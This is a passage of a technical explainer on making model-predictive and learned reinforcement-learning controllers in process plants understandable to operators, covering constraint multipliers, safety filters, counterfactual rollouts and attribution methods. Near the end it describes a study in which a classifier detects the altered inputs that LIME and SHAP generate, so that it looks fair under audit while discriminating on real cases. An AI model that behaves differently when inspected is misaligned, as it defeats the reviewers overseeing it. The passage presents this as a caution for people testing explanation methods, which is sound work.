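- The optimizer returns a multiplier for every hard limit.
- A knowledge graph, which is a map of causes and effects in the plant, records for example that sunlight raises a greenhouse's temperature and ventilation lowers it.
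- A causal-discovery algorithm called PCMCI searches months of plant data for delayed effects, such as heating that follows a drop in outdoor temperature by two hours.

The program tests five explanations in a fixed order: an active limit, a lack of workable alternatives, the prevention of a future violation, a cost saving, and a match with past patterns. It reports the first one that the evidence supports. To test a hard limit, it relaxes the active constraint with the largest multiplier and solves the control problem again. If the move changes and the plant would then cross the limit, the program names the limit as the cause. When a limit and a cost saving both contribute to a move, the program therefore gives the limit as the main explanation, even if the saving mattered more.

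In one example, a greenhouse heater switched on at 05:30. LIME, a general method that estimates which inputs influenced a single output, attributed this to low indoor and outdoor temperatures. The new method's explanation was that, without heating, the greenhouse would cool to 17.5°C by 10:30, below its minimum of 18°C. The operator can check this prediction against the forecast, whereas the LIME explanation only repeats the current readings.

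Naagarajan and colleagues tested the method on three plants. The first was a greenhouse simulation driven by recorded weather. The second was a building's heating and cooling system, with recorded household energy data. The third was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark with a reactor, a separator and a stripper. The paper describes this third case as a real operational one, but the dataset it cites is simulation data. Correctness scores for the explanations range from 0 to 1.

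| Plant | LIME | New method, shared settings | New method, thresholds tuned to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.311 | 0.478 | – |
| Building | 0.225 | 0.394 | 0.894 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.880 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 54% over LIME comes from the greenhouse. Because the greenhouse's comfort limits are penalties in the objective, they have no multipliers, and the program has to remove the penalties one at a time and solve again to find which one mattered. On the chemical process, which is closest to a refinery or chemical plant, the lead over LIME was only 0.05, and leaving out causal discovery raised the score slightly, to 0.415. The largest gain by far came from tuning the threshold above which a multiplier counts as active. For a process plant, identifying the active limits correctly seems to matter more than adding more kinds of evidence.

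Software calculated these scores by comparing each explanation's meaning and facts with those of a reference answer that people had prepared. Experts also gave 155 sets of ratings, which averaged 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts agreed very little about accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Naagarajan and colleagues leave for future work whether the explanations improve operators' decisions.

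### Limits in a learned controller

A learned controller has no multiplier to display, because its policy doesn't solve an optimization problem when it chooses a move. Its limits may exist only as penalties in its training reward. Naagarajan and colleagues' method needs access to the optimization problem, and they leave reinforcement learning without a plant model to future work. Their solution for the greenhouse doesn't carry over easily either, because removing a penalty from a learned policy means training it again, while an MPC needs only one new calculation.

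Engineers can get a multiplier from constrained training, which maximizes the expected reward $R$ while keeping an expected cost $C$, such as the time spent beyond a limit, below a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a true multiplier, but it measures how much relaxing the limit would improve the objective on average over everything that happened in training. In the usual version it is a single number, the same in normal operation as during an upset, so it can't explain a particular move.

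A safety filter gives something more specific. It takes the policy's proposed move $u_\pi$ and finds the nearest move that a plant model predicts will respect the limits:

$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s,u)\le 0$$

where $g$ is positive when a limit is broken. This small optimization has multipliers for the present state, which a screen could show. They measure how much less the filter would have to change the move if a limit were looser, and have nothing to do with profit. When the filter leaves a move alone, they are all zero, even if penalties in training had a strong effect on that move.

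The simplest filter caps each manipulated variable at its maximum. In the opening example, if a policy outputs the usual moves, the cap cuts pump 2's increase from 1.75 to 1.0 and leaves pump 1's move unchanged. If the pumps stayed at these settings, level 1 would rise by about 10 mm instead of 21, and level 2 would fall by about 7 mm. The MPC accounted for the limit and reversed pump 1's move. The policy will react to the remaining error, but it may not have learned to reverse pump 1's move if pump 2 rarely reached its maximum in training. A display that plots the policy's move beside the applied one would show the operator at once that the filter has reduced the move.

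A display can still show margins without any access to the inside of the controller. The present margin needs only a measurement and the correct limit. With a rollout, the display can add the smallest margin expected over the next $H$ steps,

$$m_{\min}=\min_{0\le j\le H}\left(y^{\max}-\hat y_{k+j}\right)$$

and the time at which it occurs. An operator who is considering a takeover can use this to judge how long there is to act, as long as the plant model is good enough.

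Margins do not show which limits influence the policy. If training heavily penalized tank levels above 20 cm in a plant with large disturbances, the policy may learn to hold the level at 18 cm. The margin then never reaches zero, so a display that lists only limits with zero margin will show no active constraint, even though the 20 cm limit is the reason for the level. A level can also sit close to a limit that had no penalty in training and no effect on the policy. "Near limit" is therefore a safer label than "limited by".

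Operators used to MPC, where a new limit affects the next move, may expect a learned controller to respond when they change a limit. A policy responds only if its designers made the limit an input and varied it during training. Otherwise, the change moves a line on the chart, and perhaps the filter's cap, but the policy still acts on the limits it was trained with. The screen should mark which limits the policy takes as inputs, so that an operator who lowers one before a risky operation knows whether the policy will adjust to it.

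## Testing a different move before making it

An operator who doubts a controller's move usually has another move in mind, and a forecast or a list of limits doesn't show what that other move would do. For example, one minute into the four-tank manoeuvre, level 1 has fallen, the controller has slowed pump 1, and the operator wants to reverse the change. The operator may ask about the controller ("why slow pump 1 instead of leaving it alone?") or about the plant ("what happens if I speed it up again?").

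The question about the controller is contrastive, meaning that it asks why one thing happened and not another that the person expected. Researchers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A computer can answer both questions with two rollouts from the same state. The fact is the ordinary rollout of the policy, and the foil runs the same plant model $\hat f$ with different moves:

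$$\hat s'_{j+1}=\hat f\big(\hat s'_j,u'_j\big),\qquad \hat s'_0=\text{the present state}$$

Here $u'$ is the operator's move during the trial, then whatever the designer assumes will follow. The operator can read the answer to "what happens if I do this?" from the foil curve alone, and the answer to "why not that?" from the gap between the curves.

The "why" answer may have nothing to do with how the network chose its move, because a policy network doesn't compare futures before it moves. The gap between the futures shows only why the move is good. If the foil turns out better, the comparison gives no reason for the controller's choice at all.

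### Four kinds of counterfactual

| What changes | Example | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | Would the controller have slowed pump 1 if level 2 had read 2 cm lower? | The policy |
| One move | What if pump 1 keeps its old speed for one control step? | The policy and a plant model |
| A move held for a period | What if pump 1 keeps its old speed for 200 seconds? | The same, plus a rule for pump 2 during the hold |
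| The policy | What if a simple on-off controller runs both pumps? | A plant model and the replacement rule |

In machine learning, "counterfactual" often means a changed measurement. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation by the part of the input that must change for the output to change. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such explanations to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. An operator can learn from them what the controller is sensitive to, but not what the plant will do under manual control.

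Changing one move has a standard measure in reinforcement learning, the advantage. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, the simulation package behind the four-tank study, define it as

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the policy throughout. The advantage is therefore the gain or loss from making move $a$ once and then following the policy. In a process plant, one move is usually too short to matter. Kim and colleagues' controller acts every 20 seconds, and running pump 1 at its old speed for a single step would change neither lower level by more than about 1.5 mm.

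Explanation displays can let the user hold a move over an interval or replace the whole policy for a while. In one test, an on-off controller switched each pump between 1 and 8 volts for 200 seconds. Level 1 dropped sharply below its setpoint and level 2 overshot.

A real takeover changes the policy, because the operator keeps reacting to the plant. Nobody has the operator's rule in a form a computer can run, so a held move is usually the closest practical substitute. It works well when an operator puts one pump in manual, sets a speed and waits, but poorly in an upset, when the operator may change both pumps every few seconds.

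The designer must also decide what happens when the hold ends. Kim and colleagues return control to the learned policy, which suits a temporary intervention. If the operator is taking over because the controller has failed, this makes the simulation too optimistic, since the simulated controller repairs damage that the real one would not. In that case the foil should keep the pumps under manual settings to the end of the chart.

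### Running the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the plant's present state and the assumed setpoints and disturbances.
2. Run the policy forward from that state to get the fact.
3. Restart from the same state and apply the operator's move for the chosen time. Either leave the other manipulated variables under the policy or fix them, and label the chart accordingly.
4. Apply the chosen assumption about handback and keep simulating well past the end of the hold.
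5. Plot both futures on the same axes. If the model includes random disturbances, use the same ones in both runs, or part of the gap will be luck.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) use a one-move version for a simulated car on a motorway. Their program forces the car to take its second-best action, lets the policy drive for several more steps, and shows the two paths side by side. They chose seven steps because a shorter run hides the difference and a longer one includes the effects of later decisions. They acknowledge that changing a single action in a continuous setting is likely to have a negligible or easily reversed effect, and suggest forcing a sequence instead. With a pump, the second-best voltage is also almost identical to the best, so the operator has to supply the alternative.

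An earlier method doesn't force the foil. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's request into extra value for the requested moves and add it to the learned value:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a),\qquad w=e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

$Q_t$ is the learned value and $Q_I$ is the bonus. The weight $w$ reduces the bonus as the distance $d$ between the simulated state and the present one grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. The foil policy therefore follows the request at first and gradually returns to the learned behaviour. The program then translates both paths into recognizable events, such as "in the forest" in the grid world, and reports those that occur in only one path. For the tanks, an event might be "level 2 more than 1 cm above setpoint".

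The resulting policy may depart from the request if doing so creates more chances to follow it later. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage over forcing the agent to comply, since it shows how the agent itself would behave. It is a drawback when an operator takes over, because a pump in manual mode stays where the operator set it. The method also assumes that the controller picks moves by their estimated value, and Kim and colleagues' controller does not.

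### Holding pump 1 for 200 seconds

Suppose 3 volts drives either pump at 10 millilitres per second. The controller slowed pump 1 to about 2.8 volts a minute ago and is about to speed up pump 2. Both levels are 3 mm below where they started. The operator asks what would happen if pump 1 went back to 3 volts for 200 seconds before the controller resumed control of it. To keep the calculation simple, pump 2 follows the controller's original schedule with or without this change, and pump 1 returns to 2.8 volts when the controller resumes control. The changes below are in millimetres from the start of the manoeuvre, so the targets are +21 for level 1 and 0 for level 2.

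| Time after the query | Level 1, controller | Level 1, pump 1 held | Level 2, controller | Level 2, pump 1 held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | +5 | +8 | less than +1 | +3 |
| 2 minutes | +13 | +17 | +1 | +8 |
| 200 seconds (handback) | +18 | +23 | +1 | +12 |
| 6 minutes | +21 | +21 | less than +1 | +6 |

The operator's move raises level 1 sooner, as the operator wanted. The drawback is that the level in tank 2 keeps rising for about 20 seconds after the handback because the upper tank is still draining. If tank 2 has spare capacity and raising level 1 is urgent, the operator's move could be the right one.

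The operator should see both levels and both pump speeds in each future. A total score is a poor substitute, partly because it depends heavily on when the comparison stops. If the score sums the squared errors in centimetres every 20 seconds, the two futures score nearly the same after three minutes (16.1 for the hold and 16.6 for the controller). After 400 seconds, the hold has reached about 26 and the controller 17. A chart that ended before the handback would have made the operator's move look better.

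A trained policy would probably respond to level 2 rising during the hold by adjusting pump 2, which would change the curves. Kim and colleagues simulated a related query with their trained controller, reversing its moves for 200 seconds to try to prevent the dip in level 1. This eased the dip at once but worsened both the dip in level 2 and overall control.

People do interrupt correct control on this equipment. *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process* (Johansson, Horch and colleagues, 1999) describes students who stopped experiments to look for faults when the plant was only responding slowly, as it does with these valve settings. The teachers found it important to tell students beforehand how long the responses take. They also stress that the switch between manual and automatic must be "bumpless", with no sudden jump in the pump voltage. A policy that reads only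 the present state will not necessarily start from the operator's setting, so the foil should include any jump when control returns to the policy.

Sometimes the operator has a result in mind rather than a move. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) describes a search for a sequence of moves that improves the outcome while staying close to the original sequence, and tests it on diabetes control and a lunar lander. For the tanks, the operator could ask, "How could level 1 have risen faster?"

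### What people learn from comparisons

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid world and asked which helped them understand the agent better. People preferred explanations of the whole strategy to those of a single action, and they favoured explanations with ample information. The survey measured only preference. The researchers note that the best next step was usually obvious in such a simple world, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

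To measure understanding, Amitai and colleagues trained three cars with different preferences for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked participants to work out which preferences were stronger in each car. Some participants saw counterfactual videos, some saw bars dividing the expected reward among the three preferences, and some saw both. A control group saw ordinary clips of the car driving. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation, while in the second, 49 people saw all three.

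| Share of correct answers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 0.31 | – |
| Counterfactual videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The videos and the bars did not differ significantly, but the combination was significantly better than every other condition. Seeing the consequences of an alternative seems to help most when people also see what the controller is trying to achieve.

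Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to how well the displays worked. In the first study, people who saw both got far more answers right than people who saw only the videos, but the two groups rated their confidence almost equally, at 4.03 and 4.04 out of 5. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last. The participants were members of the public judging a car's preferences without time pressure, so the scores are weak evidence of how an operator would handle a plant.

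Contrast can also make an explanation harder to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) taught people a simple rule that a player called Alice followed to move through a maze. Participants then used a decision tree to predict another player's moves. The complete tree gave every move directly, while the contrastive tree gave a move only where the player differed from Alice and otherwise read "same as Alice".

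People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. When both were small, the difference in speed was not significant, but people found the complete tree easier. Even when the contrastive tree was much smaller, it had no significant advantage. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. The analysis excluded 36 of the 87 participants because they failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who were fairly comfortable with the task.

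Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the extra burden may have come from keeping the known rule in mind. They tested descriptions of a whole policy rather than simulated futures, but the same burden could arise on a trend chart. If a single curve is labelled "3 mm above the controller's forecast", the operator has to add two numbers to find the level. Showing both futures as full curves on the same axes avoids this, and with only two curves the chart should stay readable.

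### When the model is wrong about the operator's move

The main objection to these displays is that the model may be wrong in the cases where the operator disagrees with the controller. Operators often disagree because they know something the model leaves out, such as a valve that has started to stick. The operator's move may also take the plant into states where engineers had little data for checking the model. The operator would then set aside sound knowledge because a wrong prediction looked convincing.

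How much this matters depends on where the error is. If the model has pump 2's flow split wrong, both predicted futures in the 200-second query are wrong in nearly the same way, so the gap between them stays almost correct, though neither curve reliably shows whether a tank will overflow. An error in pump 1's split affects the gap directly, so an operator who suspects that pump's valve has good reason to distrust the answer. For example, if pump 1 now sends 40% of its flow straight down instead of 30%, the model understates the immediate extra flow into tank 1 by a quarter and overstates the delayed extra flow into tank 2 by a sixth.

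One reply is to run the same query on a second simulator, which should use different data or equations and should not be the model that trained the policy. If the two simulators disagree about the sign of the effect, the operator knows they can't settle the question from the display. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both simulators may assume a healthy valve.

Larger plants may already have a second simulator for training operators, which connects copies of the control-room screens to a dynamic plant model. An instructor can typically freeze the model, save its state and return to it, so trainees can try two moves from the same starting point. Training sessions usually begin from prepared scenarios, so to use the simulator for a live decision, engineers would have to load the plant's current state and keep the model matched to the equipment.

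An MPC can test the operator's move with its own plant model. The computer fixes pump 1 at 3 volts for the first 200 seconds, solves the optimization again, and plots the new plan beside the old one. The new plan also shows how the controller would adjust pump 2 in response. MPC suppliers commonly offer such trials in offline simulation tools for engineers. However, the trial is subject to the model's errors, so it is no more independent than a rollout.

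The computer can use logged plant data instead of the model. It looks for past moments when the plant was in a similar state and someone made a similar move, and plots what followed. A plant that has recently moved from manual control may have plenty of examples. At Yokkaichi, one adjustment every 15 minutes would come to about 35,000 a year. Few new examples are added once a learned controller takes over, because it rarely makes the moves that operators would ask about. Old records also become less relevant as equipment changes.

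Past records can also mislead, because operators had reasons for their moves. If they mostly sped up pump 1 when tank 1 was leaking, level 1 would have hardly risen afterwards, and a simple search of the records would attribute the leak's effect to the move. The display should therefore show the individual cases, with any alarms active at the time, rather than only their average.

Neither reply lets the operator check what would have happened under the move not made. If the operator leaves the controller alone, the plant's behavior will show whether the controller's curve was right, but the curve for the foil will remain untested. A good record of ordinary forecasts is therefore only partial evidence that the answers to what-if queries are right.

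## Attributing a move to measurements

An attribution divides the controller's move among the measurements that went into it. It uses only the policy and some reference readings, so unlike forecasts and what-if tests, it doesn't depend on the accuracy of a plant model. For example, a screen might show that a high temperature closed a steam valve by 4% and a low level opened it by 1%. This tells the operator which readings the controller is reacting to, but not what the plant will do next.

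The best-known methods come from research on classifiers, which sort inputs such as images or loan applications into categories. Saulières lists LIME and SHAP among the methods that reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed from that work. Unlike a classifier's answer, a controller's move affects its next input. An attribution covers one move at a time, so it leaves out the sequence that the move belongs to.

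### What gradients, LIME and Shapley values measure

The gradient is the rate at which the move changes when one measurement changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

$$g_j(s)=\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}$$

A computer can calculate it for every input in one backward pass through the network.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input. For a controller, the computer makes many altered copies $z$ of the present state $s$, runs the policy on each, and looks for the formula $G$ that minimizes

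$$\sum_{z} w(z)\big(\pi(z)-G(z)\big)^2+\Omega(G),\qquad w(z)=e^{-D(s,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $w$ gives more influence to copies close to the present state. $D$ is a copy's distance from that state, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complicated formulas. The result is usually a weighted sum of a few measurements, and the display shows each measurement's weight.

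Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. The players are the measurements, and the payoff is the difference between the controller's move now and its move at a baseline, a reference state that the designer chooses. Measurement $i$ gets the share

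$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[v\big(S\cup\{i\}\big)-v(S)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all measurements, and $v(S)$ is the controller's output when the measurements in $S$ have their present values and the rest have baseline values. The bracket is the effect of adding measurement $i$ to $S$. The formula averages that effect over every order in which the measurements could be added. Lundberg and Lee show that, once $v$ is fixed, this is the only division that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, among them that the shares add up to the whole difference. The proof doesn't determine which baseline the designer should use.

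A pump with a maximum speed shows how far the three methods can differ. Suppose a controller runs the pump at 3 volts when the level in a tank is at its setpoint, and adds 2 volts for every centimetre the level is low, up to a maximum of 8 volts. If the level is 4 cm low, the pump is at its maximum.

| Method | Question it answers | Result for the level reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much would the move change if this reading were slightly different? | 0 volts per cm |
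| LIME | Which simple formula best matches the policy around this state? | 0 volts per cm for levels 3 to 5 cm low, about 0.3 for levels 1 to 7 cm low |
| Shapley value | How much of the difference from the baseline move is due to this reading? | 5 volts, with the setpoint as baseline |

All of these results are correct, but an operator who saw the gradient labelled "influence of level" would conclude that the level had nothing to do with the pump running at full speed. LIME's result depends on a neighbourhood that someone has to choose, and operators would rarely know which one was chosen.

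The Shapley value depends on the baseline in the same way. If the baseline is the plant ten minutes ago, when the level was already 3 cm low and the pump already at 8 volts, the level's share drops from 5 volts to zero. The baseline is the foil, the "that" in "why this and not that?", so the display should name it, for example as "compared with normal operation" or "compared with 14:10".

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computing, because the number of sets doubles with each measurement. Six inputs give 64 sets. For the 930 sensors at Kawasaki, the number of sets would have 280 digits, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample. LIME also works from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees, which would be fast enough for a controller that moves every 20 seconds.

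Even an exact attribution may not help the operator. At the start of the four-tank manoeuvre, the operator raises the setpoint for level 1 by 21 mm, and the controller slows pump 1 from 3 volts to about 2.8. The distance of level 1 from its setpoint is the only controller input that has changed. If the baseline is the moment before the setpoint change, the entire drop in voltage is attributed to that input. The display would then report that pump 1 slowed down because level 1 is too low. This is an accurate description of the network, but most operators would think it showed a fault.

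### Two sensors that always agree

Process measurements tend to move together, and many vessels have two transmitters measuring the same level. This creates a problem for attribution that better software can't fix.

Suppose two sensors always agreed during training and both now read 1, against a baseline of 0. Controller A outputs twice the reading of sensor 1, and controller B outputs the sum of both readings. Both now output 2, and the training data can't distinguish them because their outputs match whenever the sensors agree.

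One way to calculate the shares is to change the inputs independently. With sensor 1 at its present value and sensor 2 at its baseline, A outputs 2. With sensor 1 at its baseline and sensor 2 at its present value, A outputs 0. Sensor 1 therefore adds 2 whether it is changed first or second, and sensor 2 adds nothing. For B, each sensor adds 1 in either order.

The other way is to account for the correlation. The computer works out what an unknown sensor would probably read, given the sensors already known, instead of setting it to its baseline. If sensor 2 reads 1, then sensor 1 must read 1 as well, so A's expected output is already 2 before sensor 1 is known. Whichever sensor comes first gets the full 2 and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1. The calculation gives the same result for B.

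| | Shares with inputs changed independently | Shares with correlation respected | Output if sensor 2 fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Controller B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

An attribution that respects the correlation hides the fact that only B reacts when sensor 2 fails. The equal shares describe how well each reading predicts the move, which depends on the data as much as on the controller. If a technician is about to recalibrate sensor 2, the operator needs the independent version, which shows whether the controller depends on that sensor. This may be the best use of attribution in a control room, because neither a forecast nor a list of limits gives that information directly.

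Changing inputs independently runs the controller on combinations of readings, such as 1 and 0, that never occurred in training, where a neural network's output can be almost anything. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in a way that accounts for correlation between inputs, but their practical estimation methods can assume that the inputs are independent. Two products could therefore show different "SHAP values" for the same controller.

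The four-tank controller has this problem too. Its inputs include level 1 and the distance of level 1 from its setpoint. If the software changes the level but not the distance, the inputs describe a plant in which the setpoint has moved by the same amount as the level.

### Compressed air and a chemical reactor

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the fullest application of attribution to a learned process controller in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. They trained a controller for a tool factory's compressed-air system, which has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kW each. The controller reads the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds, and each compressor's current output. Its reward penalizes energy cost, excess pressure and frequent switching. On one day of recorded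 factory demand, the learned controller kept the average pressure lower than the installed controller did and used about 4% less energy.

They then examined the policy in three steps:

1. In perturbation tests, they held the pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest single compressor, and plotted the policy's output. With one compressor, the output rose smoothly. With three, it rose in jumps as the policy brought in further machines.
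2. They calculated gradients at 800 random states and averaged their sizes. Pressure mattered most in every configuration they tried.
3. They calculated Shapley values for 120 states against a baseline of 1,024 random ones. Pressure again came first, usually followed by the first forecast value. At minimum pressure, the pressure reading pushed the compressors' output up strongly, and at maximum pressure it pushed the output down.

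The first step is the easiest to interpret, because it shows what the policy does without dividing the output among inputs. Gradients and Shapley values mostly agreed, except in the case with three compressors and a three-step forecast. In that case, the Shapley values ranked the output of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all three compressors. The methods measure different things, so this doesn't show that either is wrong, but an operator whose display used only one method would have seen only one ranking.

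Two of the design choices would matter on an operator's screen. The baseline was a random mix of states, so a bar shows how the move differs from the average over that mix rather than from normal running. Bezold and colleagues also explain the sum of all the compressors' outputs. If a reading makes the policy shift load from one compressor to another, the two changes cancel and the reading gets almost no share of the attribution. This could be one reason the compressors' own readings seemed unimportant.

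Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) applied Shapley values to MPC in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*. They simulated a reactor in which an MPC adjusts the coolant temperature to hold the outlet concentration, recorded the MPC's moves under many disturbances, and trained machine-learning models to reproduce those moves. The Shapley values, which use normal operation as the baseline, explain one of these models, a neural network, so they describe the MPC only as well as the network imitates it.

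In the test, the feed concentration ramped to a new value and stayed there. All shares were zero before the ramp. The feed concentration then had the largest share, and the outlet concentration had a smaller one. The outlet's share returned to zero once the controller had brought the outlet concentration back to its setpoint, but the feed's share remained because the coolant had to stay at a new temperature to compensate for the changed feed. This could help an operator who wonders why the coolant temperature hasn't returned to normal when the outlet concentration has.

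The feed temperature stayed at its normal value throughout, so it had no share of the move at any time. A reading at its baseline gets no share however much the controller depends on it, which makes Pathak and colleagues' conclusion that feed temperature had no impact on the move too strong. The MPC uses feed temperature as a measured disturbance and would presumably respond if it changed. An operator could easily make the same mistake, so "at normal value" is a better label for a zero than "no effect".

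MPC already has a plan and a set of active limits, which explain its moves better than an imitation of it can. Attribution adds most when the relevant measurement is somewhere the operator doesn't look. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) describes an operator of an upstream unit who can't make sense of moves the MPC makes because of downstream variables. With a short list of measurements that had a downstream reading at the top, that operator would at least know which colleague to call.

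None of these three works reports a test with operators. Pathak and colleagues say their results agree with operators' understanding of the process, but they judged this themselves from one simulated disturbance.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Bezold and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for a controller after only five rounds of training. The output of compressor 1 ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once the controller has learned sensible behaviour. But a barely trained network may well depend mostly on compressor 1. In that case the attribution was faithful, meaning it matched what the network computes, and was implausible because the network was bad.

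A faithful explanation of a bad controller should look wrong, because that is how people would find out the controller is bad. If people judge explanations by whether they make sense, they will prefer methods that make every controller look sensible.

Plausibility is still the usual standard. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared Shapley values with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the present state, on a network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. For a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, both methods picked the reactor temperature, the cooling-water outlet temperature and the cooling-water valve. They differed on four other faults. When the composition of a feed varied, for example, Shapley values pointed to the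 compressor's work and the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients pointed to the reactor's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues favoured the Shapley values, partly because the variables picked by that method had moved further from normal. That is a good reason to think those variables are near the fault, but it doesn't show that the network used them.

Researchers working with images found early that an explanation's appearance can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which forced it to memorize the answers. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change in both cases.

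Plain gradients changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture with random weights as with trained ones. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the signs were scrambled, so parts that had counted for the answer now counted against it.

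Later work narrowed these conclusions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. On images built to contain several objects, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Whether a method passes or fails on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a plant.

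In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about trained reinforcement learning agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims were backed by any further experiment. They then tested some claims of this kind on Atari games by changing the game rather than the pixels.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the saliency map lit up around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap to the other side, the highlighting didn't follow it. In another game, Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score. When they altered the score in four ways, the agent played worse to varying degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to light up as they came closer to the player, but measurements showed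 practically no relation between distance and highlighting. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) presents what it describes as the first computational comparison of how faithful different maps are for such agents. It notes that the maps depend on settings the user has to choose.

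Plant measurements avoid part of this problem, because a bar labelled "level 2" refers to something definite, while a bright patch of pixels needs interpretation. But going from "the demand forecast has a large share" to "the controller anticipates demand" is the same kind of inference. Bezold and colleagues' inference is better supported than most of the claims in the survey, because the output rose with the forecast in their perturbation tests.

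Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can be built to mislead both methods. They started with classifiers that decided purely on race or gender, then added a detector for the altered copies of real cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The resulting model discriminated on real cases but used a harmless feature when it detected an altered copy. LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important in 100% of test cases on two datasets and 91% on a third. With SHAP, the figures were between 84% and 100%, although the attack on SHAP also changed some of the classifier's real decisions. Researchers have since worked on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

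The two sensors can illustrate the trick on a small scale. Suppose a controller outputs twice sensor 1 when the sensors agree to within a small tolerance, and twice sensor 2 when they don't. In normal operation, the output depends only on sensor 1, and the gradients are (2, 0). The Shapley calculation with independent inputs includes readings of (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the output depends only on sensor 2, and gives shares of (0, 2).

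Few plants need to worry about a supplier rigging a controller to pass a review, but similar errors could arise by accident. Training does little to constrain a network's output for combinations of readings that the plant never produces. These errors are most likely where many measurements are tightly linked, as in a distillation column.

### Tests a plant could run

Engineers can check an attribution method on an offline copy of the policy before operators see it.

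The most direct test is to change an input and check the move. The engineer sets the reading with the largest share to its baseline value, reruns the policy, and then does the same with a reading that has a small share. The first change should normally affect the move more. This test reveals a problem with the correlation-respecting shares for controller A, because setting sensor 2 to its baseline leaves the output at 2 even though the display gives that sensor half the credit.

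Some faithful attributions will seem wrong when engineers test them by replacing one reading at a time. Many plants have controllers that act on the higher of two readings. If both readings are 1 and the baseline is 0, each gets a share of 0.5, but replacing either one alone with 0 doesn't change the controller's output. Engineers should therefore also replace related readings together. To keep the combinations realistic, they can change the simulated plant instead of the readings, as Atrey and colleagues did. For example, adding water to an upper tank in the simulator makes all the linked levels respond as they would in the plant.

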